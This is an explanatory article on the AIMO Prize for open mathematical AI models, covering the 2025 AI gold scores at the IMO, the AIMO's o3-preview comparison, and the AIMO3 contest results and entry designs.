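# Alex Gerko's AIMO Prize after the 2025 AI gold results at the International Mathematical Olympiad

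## The AIMO Prize and the July 2025 gold results

The Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad Prize, or AIMO Prize, is a $10 million fund to encourage the open development of AI models that can reason mathematically. The London trading firm XTX Markets launched it in November 2023. Half the money is a grand prize for the first publicly shared model to perform like a gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students. In July 2025 two AI companies, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, announced within three days of each other that their unreleased models had scored at gold level on that year's problems. Neither company had entered for the AIMO Prize or won any of its money.

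The IMO dates from 1959. Each country sends a team of six, and contestants work alone on six problems over two days, with four and a half hours for three problems each day. Each problem is worth 7 points, so a perfect score is 42. At the 2025 contest, on Australia's Sunshine Coast, 67 of the 630 contestants won gold, as Axios reported in *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). Gold required 35 points, the equivalent of five complete solutions.

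Contestants earn those points for proofs. The sixth problem of 2025 was to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a grid of 2025 by 2025 squares, leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and each column. The answer is a number, but this is a proof problem because a contestant earns full marks only by showing that some arrangement achieves that number and that no arrangement does better. In a final-answer problem only the number counts, so a computer can mark it instantly, and a lucky guess scores as well as a sound argument. Proofs need human markers, whom the IMO calls coordinators. vEnhance (2025), a coordinator in both 2024 and 2025, explains in *IMO 2024 and 2025* that the coordinators write a partial-credit scheme before they see any scripts, and then settle each score in a meeting with the leader of the student's team.

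### Gerko and the rules of the prize

Alex Gerko, a mathematician by training, founded XTX Markets in 2015 and owns 75 percent of it. According to *跻身顶级富豪！46岁“数学家”AI炒股、做市，一年大赚超640亿* (2026), in the Chinese financial newspaper 证券时报 (Securities Times), he earned a doctorate from Moscow State University, did research in commutative algebra, and then held trading jobs at Deutsche Bank and GSA Capital. The article puts his fortune at about £16 billion. His firm uses machine learning to forecast the prices of more than 50,000 financial instruments. It also funds a good deal of mathematics. XTX Markets reports more than $250 million in charitable commitments over five years, and it was the IMO's principal sponsor in 2019, 2024 and 2025. Kaggle, the platform that hosts the AIMO's competitions, lists Gerko among their authors.

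Gerko's published statements are few and general. When XTX and the non-profit Renaissance Philanthropy started a grant programme for mathematical AI tools in December 2024, he said in *Announcement AI for Math Fund*, "we want to give mathematicians the tools they need to advance the field." In 2025 he gave $10 million to two projects built around Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The Mathlib Initiative, one of the two, dates the announcement to 24 July 2025, three days after Google's gold result, though a gift of that size was presumably planned well before. Press coverage and the announcements of his firm and its partners seem to include no comment from Gerko on the July results or on open versus closed models.

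The difference between open and closed models is central to the prize. A model's parameters are the numbers it acquires in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The owner of a closed model keeps its parameters private, so outsiders can use the model only through the owner, if at all. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, but its training data and code may remain secret. A fully open model comes with its parameters, training data and code. Many people call both open-weight and fully open models "open-source", which obscures that a person can run an open-weight model without being able to rebuild it.

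The AIMO Prize's *About the Prize* sets out three principles for the $5 million grand prize. A model must take the problems in the same format as human contestants and return solutions that people can read and an expert panel can mark by the usual olympiad criteria. It must perform at IMO gold standard in a competition that the AIMO has approved. And its makers must have followed the AIMO's "public sharing protocol" by the time the prize is awarded. The AIMO left that protocol rather vague, but it would be odd for it to require less than the first of the AIMO's smaller contests did in 2024. For that contest, the AIMO Prize's *The Progress Prize* requires teams to publish their code, methodology, data and model parameters openly to be eligible.

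These smaller contests, the progress prizes, share up to $5 million and use final-answer problems that get harder with each contest. The 2024 pool was $1.048 million. Of this, $253,952 was for the top five teams, and the rest would go to the first team to solve at least 47 of 50 problems on both of Kaggle's leaderboards. The public leaderboard ranks entries on one hidden set of problems during the contest, and the private one ranks them once, on a second hidden set, to decide the winners. Numina, a French non-profit, won the 2024 contest and $131,000. NemoSkills, a team of researchers, some from the chipmaker NVIDIA, won $262,000 in 2025 on problems of about national-olympiad level.

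### Two gold scores in three days

On 28 June 2025, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard wrote in *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025*, a thread that Jiang (2025) opened on the Lean community's forum, that he was nervous about "possible chaos which might unfold in July." He worried that companies could mark their own work, or let a model make a hundred attempts and pick the best by hand, and that nobody would hear from those that did badly. Joseph Myers, an IMO coordinator, added that a fair test needed markers who had assessed the students' scripts on the same problems, since the IMO's marking schemes are not public.

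The IMO reached an agreement with several companies, but OpenAI was not among them. According to Mikhail Samin, an X user whose posts appear in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025), the companies' representatives met IMO officials on 16 July and agreed to hold their announcements until 28 July or later. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said that the IMO had written to OpenAI about two months earlier to offer a version of the contest in Lean, that OpenAI had declined because it was working in natural language, and that nobody had then proposed a natural-language alternative.

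On Saturday 19 July, the last day of the contest, Alexander Wei of OpenAI announced on X that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems, for 35 points. It offered no solution to the sixth. The model had read the official problem statements and written its proofs in natural language, in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access. Three former IMO medallists had marked each proof independently and then agreed on the scores.

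Google DeepMind followed on Monday 21 July with the same score. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) describes a version of Gemini that explores several approaches in parallel and combines them before answering. The team had trained it further on theorem-proving data, given it a collection of good solutions to earlier problems and added some general hints about IMO problems to its instructions. It too worked in natural language and within the time limit. A year earlier, DeepMind's systems had earned 28 points, a silver-medal score, but experts had to translate the problems into formal languages such as Lean, and the computation took two to three days.

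IMO coordinators marked DeepMind's proofs by the criteria they had used for the students, and the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score of 35 points. That is better evidence than a verdict from graders the company had recruited itself, but it covers less than the word "officially" in the headline suggests. Luong and Lockhart note at the foot of their announcement that the IMO confirmed the answers but did not validate the system or the process behind them. Dolinar had made the same point on 19 July, in a closing-day statement that appears in Jiang's thread: the IMO could not vouch for how much compute (processing power) a company had used, whether people had helped, or whether anyone could reproduce the result. In *IMO 2025*, sragavan99 (2025), a volunteer on the problem-setting and grading staff, went further and called claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best",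 because consulting a few coordinators individually is not the IMO's full marking process. Both companies published their proofs, so any mathematician can check the mathematics, but outsiders have only the companies' word for the conditions under which the models produced it.

The timing caused more anger than the grading did. OpenAI posted within an hour of the students receiving their medals, by sragavan99's account, and that evening employees of another AI company approached graders at dinner with laptops open and asked for marks on the spot. A few hours after OpenAI's post, Myers wrote on the Lean forum that he had spoken to the IMO's secretary general, Ria van Huffel, at the closing party. Van Huffel was happy for him to pass on that the jury and coordinators generally thought it "rude and inappropriate" for AI developers to announce results so close to the contest. He added that the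 coordinators thought companies should wait at least a week. Myers said he could not speak for the IMO or its board.

The phrase spread quickly and was misattributed along the way. A news report, *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*, still credited it to a coordinator, but TBPN Digest's *Human teenagers outscored Google DeepMind and OpenAI at the International Math Olympiad* (2025) credited it to the mathematician Terence Tao. It also wrongly called Tao the founder of the IMO, which began before he was born. Tao's actual post from those days was about method. He pointed out that a student team would do far better with extra days, or with a leader who submitted only the best of six attempts, and he declined to comment on any self-reported AI result whose methodology the company had not disclosed before the contest.

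In his defence, Brown said he had told one organiser about the post beforehand, and that OpenAI had waited until the closing ceremony was over, as the organiser asked. The coordinator in the news report said OpenAI posted before the ceremony ended. Brown is probably right about the sequence, because Myers complained only that the post came before the closing party, and sragavan99 also places it after the medals. OpenAI seems to have kept the one promise it made, but it had not sought the terms that the cooperating companies accepted. Its post led Google to announce its own result a week earlier than planned. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said the IMO had given Google permission to do so.

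### Why neither system qualified

Both systems would have had a good case on the mathematics. They worked from the same problem statements as the students and wrote proofs that people could read, though several readers found OpenAI's terse style hard to follow. Both scored 35, the exact threshold for gold, so losing one point would have meant silver. That narrow margin matters more for OpenAI, because its graders did not have the IMO's marking scheme. An AIMO panel might well have confirmed both scores.

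The rule about approved competitions excluded them both. The AIMO runs its own contests and is not formally part of the IMO. In June, someone on the Lean forum suggested that a person from the AIMO might make a "semi-official translation" of the coming problems into Lean. Buzzard, who sits on the AIMO's advisory committee, replied that "AIMO prize has nothing to do with IMO 2025". Under the rule, even a fully open model that scored the same 35 points on the same weekend would not have won the $5 million.

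Both companies also did not meet the public sharing condition. Wei said that OpenAI did not plan to release anything with this level of mathematical ability for several months. Google promised a version to selected testers, including mathematicians, and later to paying subscribers, but letting people query a model does not make its parameters, code or training data public. The AIMO requires publication only by the time of the award, so a company that had won an approved competition could still have met this condition afterwards, but neither company showed any sign of wanting to.

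All of this was deliberate. On the day the prize launched, the machine-learning researcher Jason Rute raised a concern in *AI Math Olympiad Prize*, a thread started by David Renshaw (2023). Rute worried that a technology company might take IMO gold with proprietary components and fail to qualify, leaving other teams to spend a year publicly reproducing the result for the prize money. Renshaw replied that this "sounds like a good outcome to me".

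### The argument over waiving openness

Within hours of Google's announcement, people were asking whether to relax a rule of this kind in a different contest, the IMO Grand Challenge, an older proposal by researchers associated with Lean. That contest gives the AI each problem in Lean and requires a Lean proof that the software can check within ten minutes. Its supporters also understood it to require open source. Buzzard had long seen a difficulty with the format, because many IMO problems use the word "determine" rather than "prove", and he had never worked out how to state those formally. The AIMO avoids this difficulty by using natural language throughout.

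In *gdm claims gold medal*, the thread that Thaman (2025) started on 21 July, a participant with the username Ad Astra argued that the challenge was meant to produce a gold medal by verifiable and reproducible means, and that open source was only one way to do this. Since the IMO had checked Google's solutions and Google was about to let mathematicians try the model, Ad Astra thought the organisers could "loosen up the open source restriction a bit". Kunvar Thaman replied that "you cannot waive off the pre-agreed upon criteria post-hoc". Buzzard, speaking about the Grand Challenge and not for the AIMO, disagreed about the intent, which he wrote "was absolutely to demand the use of interactive theorem provers and open source methods".

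Thaman's reply is sound on grounds of fairness, since other teams had chosen their methods with the rules in mind. Ad Astra's argument is also weak because checking the answers is not the same as checking the system. The coordinators established that five proofs were correct, but they could not establish whether the model would succeed again or what the attempt had cost. Testing a later version of the model cannot settle those questions either. The argument is weaker still when applied to the AIMO. There might be other ways to verify a result, but XTX put up the money to get a publicly shared model, and a waiver would have meant paying $5 million for something else. The best case for relaxing the rule is Rute's 2023 concession that perhaps only the progress matters, but then a prize was hardly needed, because the companies were making that progress without one.

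The AIMO said little relevant to the two scores. In its closing-day statement, the IMO welcomed the AIMO as a competition for "open-source AI models" and announced an AIMO update for later that morning, with a video from NemoSkills. It separately mentioned that companies had privately tested closed models on that year's problems. No AIMO comment on the gold results is known from the following weeks. In July, the AIMO's manager, Simon Frieder, spoke at ICML, a large machine-learning conference. In his abstract, *AIMO Remarks* (Frieder, 2025), he said that open-source models were "rapidly closing the gap" with proprietary ones wherever researchers agree on the right benchmark, and that both kinds had comparable limitations where they do not.

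The abstract does not mention the gold scores, which seem to conflict with its first claim. Few benchmarks are more widely accepted than the IMO, and vEnhance notes that in an evaluation by the testing project MathArena, public models could consistently solve only one of the six problems. But Frieder's claim was about a trend, and two results from unreleased systems could not show how far behind the open models were or how fast they were catching up. Measuring that required giving open and closed models the same unseen problems, which the AIMO did in a comparison it published in September.

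## The AIMO's test of OpenAI's o3-preview against open models

Simon Frieder reported the comparison on 5 September 2025 in a post for the AIMO Prize. He wrote in its title that the gap by which open-source large language models, the kind used in chatbots, trail commercial ones in olympiad mathematics "is shrinking". The post is the AIMO's fullest public statement on open and closed models, but its data came from a test in March 2025, four months before the gold results. The closed model was o3-preview, an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that the company had first shown in December 2024. Frieder does not discuss the July systems in the post, and its scores cannot be used to tell how far ahead of the open models those systems were.

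### The problems and the scores

For the test, the AIMO used the 50 problems from the public leaderboard of AIMO2, its second progress prize. The organisers had published ten of AIMO2's 110 problems as samples and split the rest between its two leaderboards. In one sample, three airlines fly from an island every 100, 120 and 150 days respectively, and the solver must find the longest run of days without a flight that is guaranteed whatever the airlines' schedules. The answer is 79. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a random guess has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right. In *2nd AIMO Progress Prize* (Rute, 2024), a thread on the Lean community's forum, Alex Meiburg pointed out that a program could solve the airline problem by trying every schedule, but he thought most of the other samples needed some mathematical insight first.

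Contamination, the presence of test problems or their solutions in a model's training data, can ruin a test like this. Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues (2025), the NemoSkills team that won AIMO2, note in *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* that the problems had never appeared online. Entries on Kaggle also ran offline, and the AIMO took precautions against leaks when it tested OpenAI's model. The open teams, however, could each submit once a day and see their score on these same 50 problems, so they had spent months finding what worked on them by trial and error. This probably inflated the best public scores a little.

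o3-preview ran at three compute settings. The AIMO set its scores beside those of the open AIMO2 entries, and it also ran the two best of these on much stronger hardware.

| Entry | Conditions | Correct out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| o3-preview | Lowest compute setting | 43 |
| o3-preview | Middle compute setting | 46 |
| o3-preview | Highest compute setting | 47 |
| o3-preview | Second-ranked answers also count | 50 |
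| Two best open entries | Kaggle's four L4 GPUs | 33 and 34 |
| The same two entries | Eight H100 GPUs | 35 and 35 |
| Top five open entries | Any correct answer counts | 38 |
| All 2,000-plus teams | Any correct answer counts | 47 |

NemoSkills won AIMO2 with 34, but that score is from the private leaderboard's problems, and NVIDIA's *Math Test?* mentions that the team's model had done less well on the public set. OpenAI's o3-preview scored 50 only with credit for its second choice. The Kaggle teams had one answer per problem, and under that rule o3-preview's best score was 47. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, cites the test as commercial models solving all 50 problems "with sufficient compute" but doesn't mention the credit for second choices.

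### What stronger hardware changed

Kaggle gave each entry five hours for 50 problems, or six minutes a problem, on four L4s, fairly modest graphics processors. An H100 is far faster and has more than three times the memory. Moving to eight H100s gained one entry two problems and the other one problem, which suggests that Kaggle's limits were not the main thing holding the open models back.

Even those gains could be luck. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same entry scores differently from run to run. A participant in Rute's thread reported that a notebook that scored 10 could score 13 to 15 when resubmitted. Nitarach later ran one unchanged system 21 times on 50 AIMO3 problems and found a standard deviation of 1.7 points. If the AIMO2 entries varied about as much, the difference between two runs of the same entry would have a standard deviation of about 2.4 points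 (1.7 times the square root of 2), which is more than either entry gained. The eight-point gap between o3-preview's lowest score and the open entries' 35 is more than three times that, so chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain it.

NemoSkills' account of its entry helps explain why extra hardware might do so little. The team had already worked around much of the time limit. It stored the model's parameters at lower numerical precision and used a small helper model to draft a few tokens (short pieces of text) at a time for the main model to check. These changes raised the speed from 210 to 554 tokens a second, with little effect on accuracy in two sets of American competition problems. The system gave each problem 350 seconds, plus up to 210 more saved from easier ones. It also ran many attempts at once and moved on when the first four or five to finish gave the same answer.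 These measures may have left few problems that the model could solve with more time.

The AIMO also kept to the models that the teams had built for four L4s, although eight H100s could have held much larger ones. NemoSkills had used a model with 14 billion parameters, trained mainly on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger open model. Moshkov and colleagues compared the two on 975 mathematics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, which gives some idea of how much size mattered. On single attempts, their Kaggle model got 5.7 percent right and DeepSeek-R1 got 10.5 percent. They had also developed GenSelect, in which a model compares several candidate solutions and picks the most promising, but they could not fit it into their entry in time. The score of 35 is therefore a fair measure of what the AIMO2 models could do with fewer constraints,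 but it probably understates what the best open models could have done on eight H100s in March 2025.

### Does the gap nearly close at equal cost?

Frieder argues that the gap between o3-preview and the open models nearly closes after accounting for compute. The lowest setting of o3-preview cost less than $1 a problem, similar to the cost of renting hardware for the open entries. At about that price, o3-preview solved 43 problems and the two best open entries solved 35 each. Frieder gives the difference as seven, but it is eight. The top five open entries together solved 38, five fewer than o3-preview.

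Comparing models at equal cost makes sense because a company can often raise its model's score by letting it work for longer. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that o3-preview scored 76 percent on the organization's benchmark of abstract visual puzzles, and 88 percent when it was allowed roughly 172 times as much compute. The AIMO's test may have used different settings, but comparing o3-preview's 47 with a Kaggle score as if both models had run on the same budget would be misleading.

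Dollars are a loose measure of compute here. OpenAI did not disclose the hardware that o3-preview ran on, and it never sold the model, so there was no market price to check the figure against. ARC Prize had the same difficulty and had to estimate what its own o3-preview runs cost, later revising the estimates using the price of a different model, o3-pro. A model's price can also be well above or below what it costs to run. The AIMO's figures support the claim that o3-preview's lowest setting was not far more expensive than the open entries, but they are too rough to support much more. Even if they are exactly right, o3-preview still did better, missing seven problems while the open entries missed 15 each.

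The score of 38 does not support the argument, because it counts a problem as solved if any of the five entries got it right. Someone who ran all five would often have several different answers and no way of knowing which to trust. Running five entries also uses the compute of five, although the comparison was meant to hold compute equal. Moshkov and colleagues show how much this way of counting can add to a score. On 256 competition problems, the most common answer from 16 attempts by their merged model was right 69.1 percent of the time, while at least one of the 16 attempts was right 81.3 percent of the time.

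Pooling all the teams is worse. It produces 47, the same as o3-preview's best score, but NVIDIA puts the number of teams at over 2,200. If 2,200 teams had each picked a random number from 0 to 999 for every problem, the chance that at least one of them was right on a given problem would be 1 − 0.999^2200, or about 89 percent, so the pool would have gotten around 44 of the 50 right. Lucky guesses probably account for far fewer of the actual 47, because real entries do not guess at random, and many of them ran the same few open models and would have made the same mistakes. The pooled score is still poor evidence of what open models could do, because random guessing could nearly match it.

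### Was the gap shrinking?

Frieder's title uses the word "shrinking", but it takes at least two measurements to show that a gap is shrinking, and the AIMO had made only one. For the open models' side of the gap, there are earlier scores on the same 50 problems, because people in Rute's thread kept track of the public leaderboard. The top score was 7 in October 2024, a few days after the contest opened. It rose from 10 to 18 in late November, apparently because of the newly released open model QwQ-32B-Preview. It reached 27 in January 2025, after the organisers allowed DeepSeek-R1, and 34 by the end. Rute expected a jump every time a new open reasoning model came out, and wondered whether the contestants' own ideas would matter much by comparison.

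That is very fast progress in under six months. But Frieder reports no closed model's score from October 2024 to compare with the 7, so the open models could have been catching up or only keeping pace. The AIMO exists to promote open models, so it had some reason to believe they were catching up, though it also published the figures needed to dispute that.

Broader measurements do not show a steady narrowing either. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks of various abilities, found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 appeared. If that is right, the AIMO happened to run its test near the low point, and the gap had widened again by the time Frieder published the result. The same analysis found open models 8 to 10 months behind on benchmarks with private data but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones, which is a good reason to prefer unpublished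 problems like the AIMO's. The research group Epoch AI once estimated an average lag of three months on its index of general capability, and later estimated four months for the period since January 2026. These estimates differ only slightly, and neither is specific to mathematics.

In 2026, the measured gap between open and closed models in mathematics depended heavily on the testing method. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), by MathArena, found the best open model, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, 20 percent behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 overall, and the gap between open and closed models was larger on tests that are not marked by final answer. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) put open and closed models through the same workflow of solving, reviewing and revising, and the open model Kimi K3 got full marks on the 2026 IMO problems. Without the workflow, the open models trailed GPT-5.6 in most of the competitions. This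 fits Frieder's view that raw scores can exaggerate the difference between models, although the contest can't show whether another model is better than one that already has full marks.

In his ICML talk in July, Frieder had been more careful, claiming only that the gap was closing on tasks with an agreed benchmark. The talk drew on the best AIMO2 entries and also covered work beyond olympiad-style problems. He said open and closed models had similar limitations on other tasks, but in MathArena's results, open models were further behind on some newer and less settled kinds of test, such as proofs and research-level mathematics. Those results came almost a year after the talk, however, and both groups may well have been equally poor at such tasks when Frieder spoke.

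### The case for open models on other grounds

The AIMO also argues that science needs open models because other researchers must be able to reproduce a result. This argument does not depend on the size of the gap. In this test, the AIMO could move two teams' entries to different hardware and see what changed. Nobody outside OpenAI can run o3-preview to check its score of 43. When OpenAI released a model under the name o3 in April 2025, it confirmed to ARC Prize that this was a different model from the one ARC Prize had tested in December.

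Having a model's parameters does not guarantee the same score twice. Moshkov and colleagues set their model to choose the likeliest next token every time, which should make its output identical, but they still got different solutions from identical instructions. They suspected that tiny numerical errors were building up. People can keep running an open model to measure how much its results vary, but they can do this with a closed model only as long as its owner offers it unchanged.

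A model's parameters are also not enough to reproduce its training. NemoSkills published its code, its models and its dataset of 540,000 problems and 3.2 million written solutions, which is much more than most makers of open-weight models release. But the team started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B-Base, and Alibaba has not released the data it used to train that model. Other researchers can repeat what NemoSkills did to the base model, but they cannot rebuild it or search its training data for problems like the ones in the test.

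## The third progress prize and the contests that followed

The AIMO opened its third progress prize, AIMO3, on Kaggle in November 2025 with a pot of $2.2 million, about two months after Frieder's post on the shrinking gap. Toulon, in *Finance's biggest UK taxpayer has a $10m math problem*, reported that the top five places would pay between $16,000 and $262,000, with some smaller prizes. Most of the money, $1,589,248, was for a team that could solve 47 of the 50 problems.

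The problems were harder than before. Yoshihara (2026), a member of the team from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, places them between national-olympiad and IMO level in the talk *SOTAのさらに先へ*. All 110 problems were newly written, with ten used as samples and 50 for each of the two leaderboards. The AIMO still marked only the final answer, but the answer could now be any whole number from 0 to 99,999, which cut the chance of guessing correctly at random from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000.

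Each entry had five hours on a single H100, which was much faster than AIMO2's four L4s but had slightly less memory than the four combined. Teams could start from open-weight models that others had trained, but in practice memory limited which ones they could use. In the Lean community forum thread *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund*, Deleted User 968128 (2025) put the limit at roughly the size of gpt-oss-120b, which has 117 billion parameters. This ruled out the largest open models, such as DeepSeek-R1. Even so, the top public score had reached 38 out of 50 by 1 December.

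The launch publicity also promised "industry-leading compute resources". The H100 was part of that, but it is less clear what entrants got for training their models. The Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, a separate contest for researchers who study the finished AIMO3 entries, offers up to 128 H200 GPUs. The challenge's page also says that the AIMO now requires winning teams to write a report on how they trained their models.

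### Nobody reached 47

More than 4,000 teams entered, and none won the largest award. Nakago (2026), another member of the Sakana AI team, says in the talk *Easy to Guess, Hard to Verify* that nobody scored 47. Nitarach gives AIMO3's result as 46, but that was the top score on the public leaderboard while the contest was still running. The private leaderboard decided the prizes, and Nakago says the final ranking differed a good deal from the provisional one.

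*Fields Model Day with AIMO Winners and Organisers* (2026), an event notice from Japan's National Institute of Informatics, lists Shuhei Kobayakawa as the author of the third-best solution. Neither the notice nor Nakago's talk names the winner or gives the winning score. The notice also mentions over $2.5 million in prizes awarded this year, which AIMO3 alone cannot account for. Nobody claimed its $1.59 million for 47 problems, so it had only about $0.6 million left to pay out. The larger figure may include other AIMO contests or prize money that nobody won.

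The ranking depended a lot on luck. Entries received the problems one at a time, in random order, and had to answer each before seeing the next, so a team could not save time for the problems that needed it. Nakago describes a risky strategy of spending little time on the hardest problems and hoping that the first few attempts were right. This lowered an entry's average score but made very high scores more likely. He estimates that if 200 teams took this approach, about four would reach 45, and a steadier entry with a better average would have almost no chance of beating all four.

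The AIMO tried to limit this by running each submission twice and averaging the scores, as Yoshihara notes. If single runs vary with a standard deviation of 1.7 points, as Nitarach measured for one system, averaging two lowers that to about 1.2, which is still enough to reorder teams one or two points apart. Nakago suggested showing entries all the problems at the start next time, or letting them give several answers with a confidence for each. He conceded that the second idea would be harder to understand and might help teams extract the answers from the public leaderboard.

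### How an entry worked

Nitarach's system was typical in its design and is unusually well documented. It used gpt-oss-120b as released, with no further training. The parameters fit in the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory only because they were stored at low precision, and they still took up about 75 gigabytes. After setting aside time for startup and delays, the system had 17,100 seconds for 50 problems, or 342 seconds each. As it worked, it divided the remaining time equally among the problems left.

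For each problem, the system started eight attempts at once with the same instructions, which differed because the model picks its words partly at random. Each attempt could write Python code, run it and continue reasoning from the output, which helps with searching small cases or checking algebra. If four attempts agreed on an answer greater than 1, the system cancelled the rest. Otherwise it took a vote in which each attempt had a weight of 1 + 1/(entropy + 0.1). Entropy here is higher when the model's probabilities are spread more evenly over possible next words. An attempt with an entropy of 0.4 would have a weight of 3, and one with 0.9 a weight of 2.

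Nitarach then changed one thing at a time to see what would raise the score on the public leaderboard. The main idea was to give the eight attempts different strategies, such as starting with small cases or working backwards, so that they would be less likely to make the same mistake.

| Setup | Runs | Score out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, eight attempts, standard instructions | 21 | 39.3 on average |
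| Three of the eight attempts use other strategies | 1 | 40 |
| Five of the eight use other strategies | 1 | 40 |
| Six of the eight use other strategies | 1 | 38 |
| All eight start with small cases | 1 | 37 |
| All eight work backwards | 1 | 39 |
| All eight classify the problem first | 1 | 36 |
| All eight write code first | 3 | 37.7 on average |
| gpt-oss-20b, eight attempts | 3 | 31.0 on average |
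| gpt-oss-20b, 32 attempts | 1 | 26 |
| Nemotron-Super-120B, three attempts | 1 | 23 |

Nitarach concludes that changing the instructions moves the score by about two points either way, while changing the model moves it by eight. The claim about the model is well supported. With the same pipeline and number of attempts, the smaller gpt-oss-20b scored 35 in its best run, more than four points below the larger model's average. Running it 32 times per problem lowered its score, which Nitarach attributes to each attempt having less time.

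The evidence about instructions is weaker. Nitarach writes that more diversity steadily lowers the score, but two of the three mixed setups scored slightly above the average and the third slightly below. With one run each and a standard deviation of 1.7, these results are compatible with no effect. A single run can also mislead, as the first run with the code-first instructions did when it scored 41, which looked like an improvement, before the next two scored 38 and 34. Nitarach's best score of 42 with the standard setup could also be due to chance. By the paper's own estimate, each run had a 5.6 percent chance of reaching 42, so there was about a 70 percent chance that at least one of 21 runs would.

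The results also do not quite support the paper's advice to use the largest model that fits. Nemotron-Super-120B is about as large as gpt-oss-120b and scored only 23. It had three attempts per problem instead of eight, but gpt-oss-120b still scored 36 with three, so the number of attempts probably explains only a small part of the difference.

OpenAI, which is best known for closed models, made gpt-oss-120b, the model that many entrants in this contest for open models were building on. It had published the model's parameters, but not the training data, in August 2025, a few weeks after announcing its closed system's IMO score. Sakana AI's team trained gpt-oss-120b further, but Nakago said it was very difficult to improve a model of that size with the mathematical datasets available to researchers, while a 20-billion-parameter model was easy to improve. Sakana AI has since published its version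 of the model and the dataset it used.

### Do the attempts make the same mistakes?

If attempts err independently and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of attempts grows. If the attempts tend to go wrong together, extra votes add less. Nitarach expresses this with a formula for the effective number of votes, N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the number of attempts and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts are worth 8/(1 + 7 × 0.3) = 8/3.1, or about 2.6 independent ones, so making them more diverse could help a lot.

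Nitarach reports that the measured correlation was negative on all 19 problems where it could be calculated, averaging −0.122 on those with at least seven attempts. Nitarach takes this to mean that the attempts were already as independent as they could be, so varied instructions had no correlation left to remove.

The measurement cannot show this, because the formula gives a negative number whatever the model does. It takes the share of pairs of attempts on a problem in which both are right, subtracts p², where p is the share of attempts that are right, and divides by p(1 − p). If five of eight attempts are right, the share of pairs is 20/56, p² is 25/64, and the result is −0.143. The result depends only on the number of attempts, N, because the formula always reduces to −1/(N − 1). That is −1/7 for eight attempts and −1/15 for 16, exactly the values in the paper. Nitarach's experiments still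 found no benefit from varied instructions, but the explanation for that is unsupported.

Tests by the contest's organisers give good reason to think that the attempts often shared their mistakes. The organisers ran gpt-oss-120b many times on the private problems and counted how often at least one attempt was right. Nitarach reports a score of about 45.5 out of 50 for 20 attempts (pass@20), with a 95 percent confidence interval from 43 to 48, and about 49 for 100 attempts (pass@100). Across both leaderboards, only one problem went unsolved in every attempt.

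Nakago, drawing on the same analysis, says an open model could reach 47 with 20 attempts. Unlike the pooled score of all the AIMO2 teams, these figures include almost no lucky guesses, since 100 random guesses would contain the right answer to only about one problem in a thousand.

However, a contestant gets no credit for a right answer among the system's attempts unless the system selects it, and in AIMO3 the system had nothing to check an answer against. Nakago calls such problems "easy to guess, hard to verify" and contrasts them with factoring a large number, where finding the factors is hard but anyone can multiply them to check. Voting is a poor substitute for checking when the model gives a particular wrong answer more often than the right one. If it gives the right answer 30 percent of the time and the same wrong answer 40 percent of the time, a single attempt is right 30 percent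 of the time, but a vote among hundreds of attempts is almost always wrong.

Nitarach attributes the gap between voting and pass@20 to this problem and puts it at six points. The paper describes the gap as the difference between its best run and pass@20, but 45.5 minus 42 is 3.5. The difference is about six points if the average of 39.3 is used instead of the best run. Even that comparison is rough, because the 39.3 comes from the public problems and the 45.5 from the private ones. It also compares eight attempts with 20, and some of the right answers among the 20 would not have appeared among the first eight. Bad selection probably does lower the score, but these figures don't properly measure the loss.

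Entrants tried several ways to select answers better. One was recursive self-aggregation, in which the model reads several of its earlier attempts, writes an improved solution, and repeats this with the new solutions. Another team had parallel attempts share their code results as they ran. These methods let the model compare lines of reasoning, which seems more promising than only counting answers, but they use time that could have gone to further attempts. With about six minutes per problem, no team reached 47 with them.

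### Fully open models and written proofs

In late June 2026, the AIMO Prize (2026) announced a contest with new rules on models and grading. Entrants could build only on three families of fully open models, OLMo, SmolLM and Apertus, and experts would grade their proofs for six IMO-style problems.

The rule about models was far stricter than AIMO3's. It would have excluded gpt-oss-120b and NemoSkills' winning AIMO2 entry, which started from an Alibaba model. The rule let researchers search an entry's training data for the source of a method or for a problem like the one it had solved. It probably also weakened performance, since the permitted model families have generally trailed the best open-weight models.

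Proofs also make selection harder. A system can instantly compare two attempts that each end in a number, but two correct proofs of the same statement may have hardly a sentence in common, so it can't select a proof by vote. It needs some way to judge whether an argument holds.

The AIMO does not seem to have published scores from this contest. NII's notice for a 21 July event describes Yi-Chia Chen of Waseda University as the winner of two AIMO awards, the MathCorpus Prize and the ProofPilot Prize. The name ProofPilot would suit a trial proof-writing contest, but the notice doesn't connect the prize with the June announcement, and less than four weeks separated the two.

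### Open models at the 2026 IMO

By then, an open-weight system had won a gold-level score at the IMO itself. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's official entry, which scored 30 points against a gold threshold of 29. Official IMO graders marked all of its proofs, awarding full marks for four of the six problems and a single point for each of the other two, the third and the sixth. The system worked in natural language, without tools or internet access, and found everything it submitted within 100 minutes of the start of each session.

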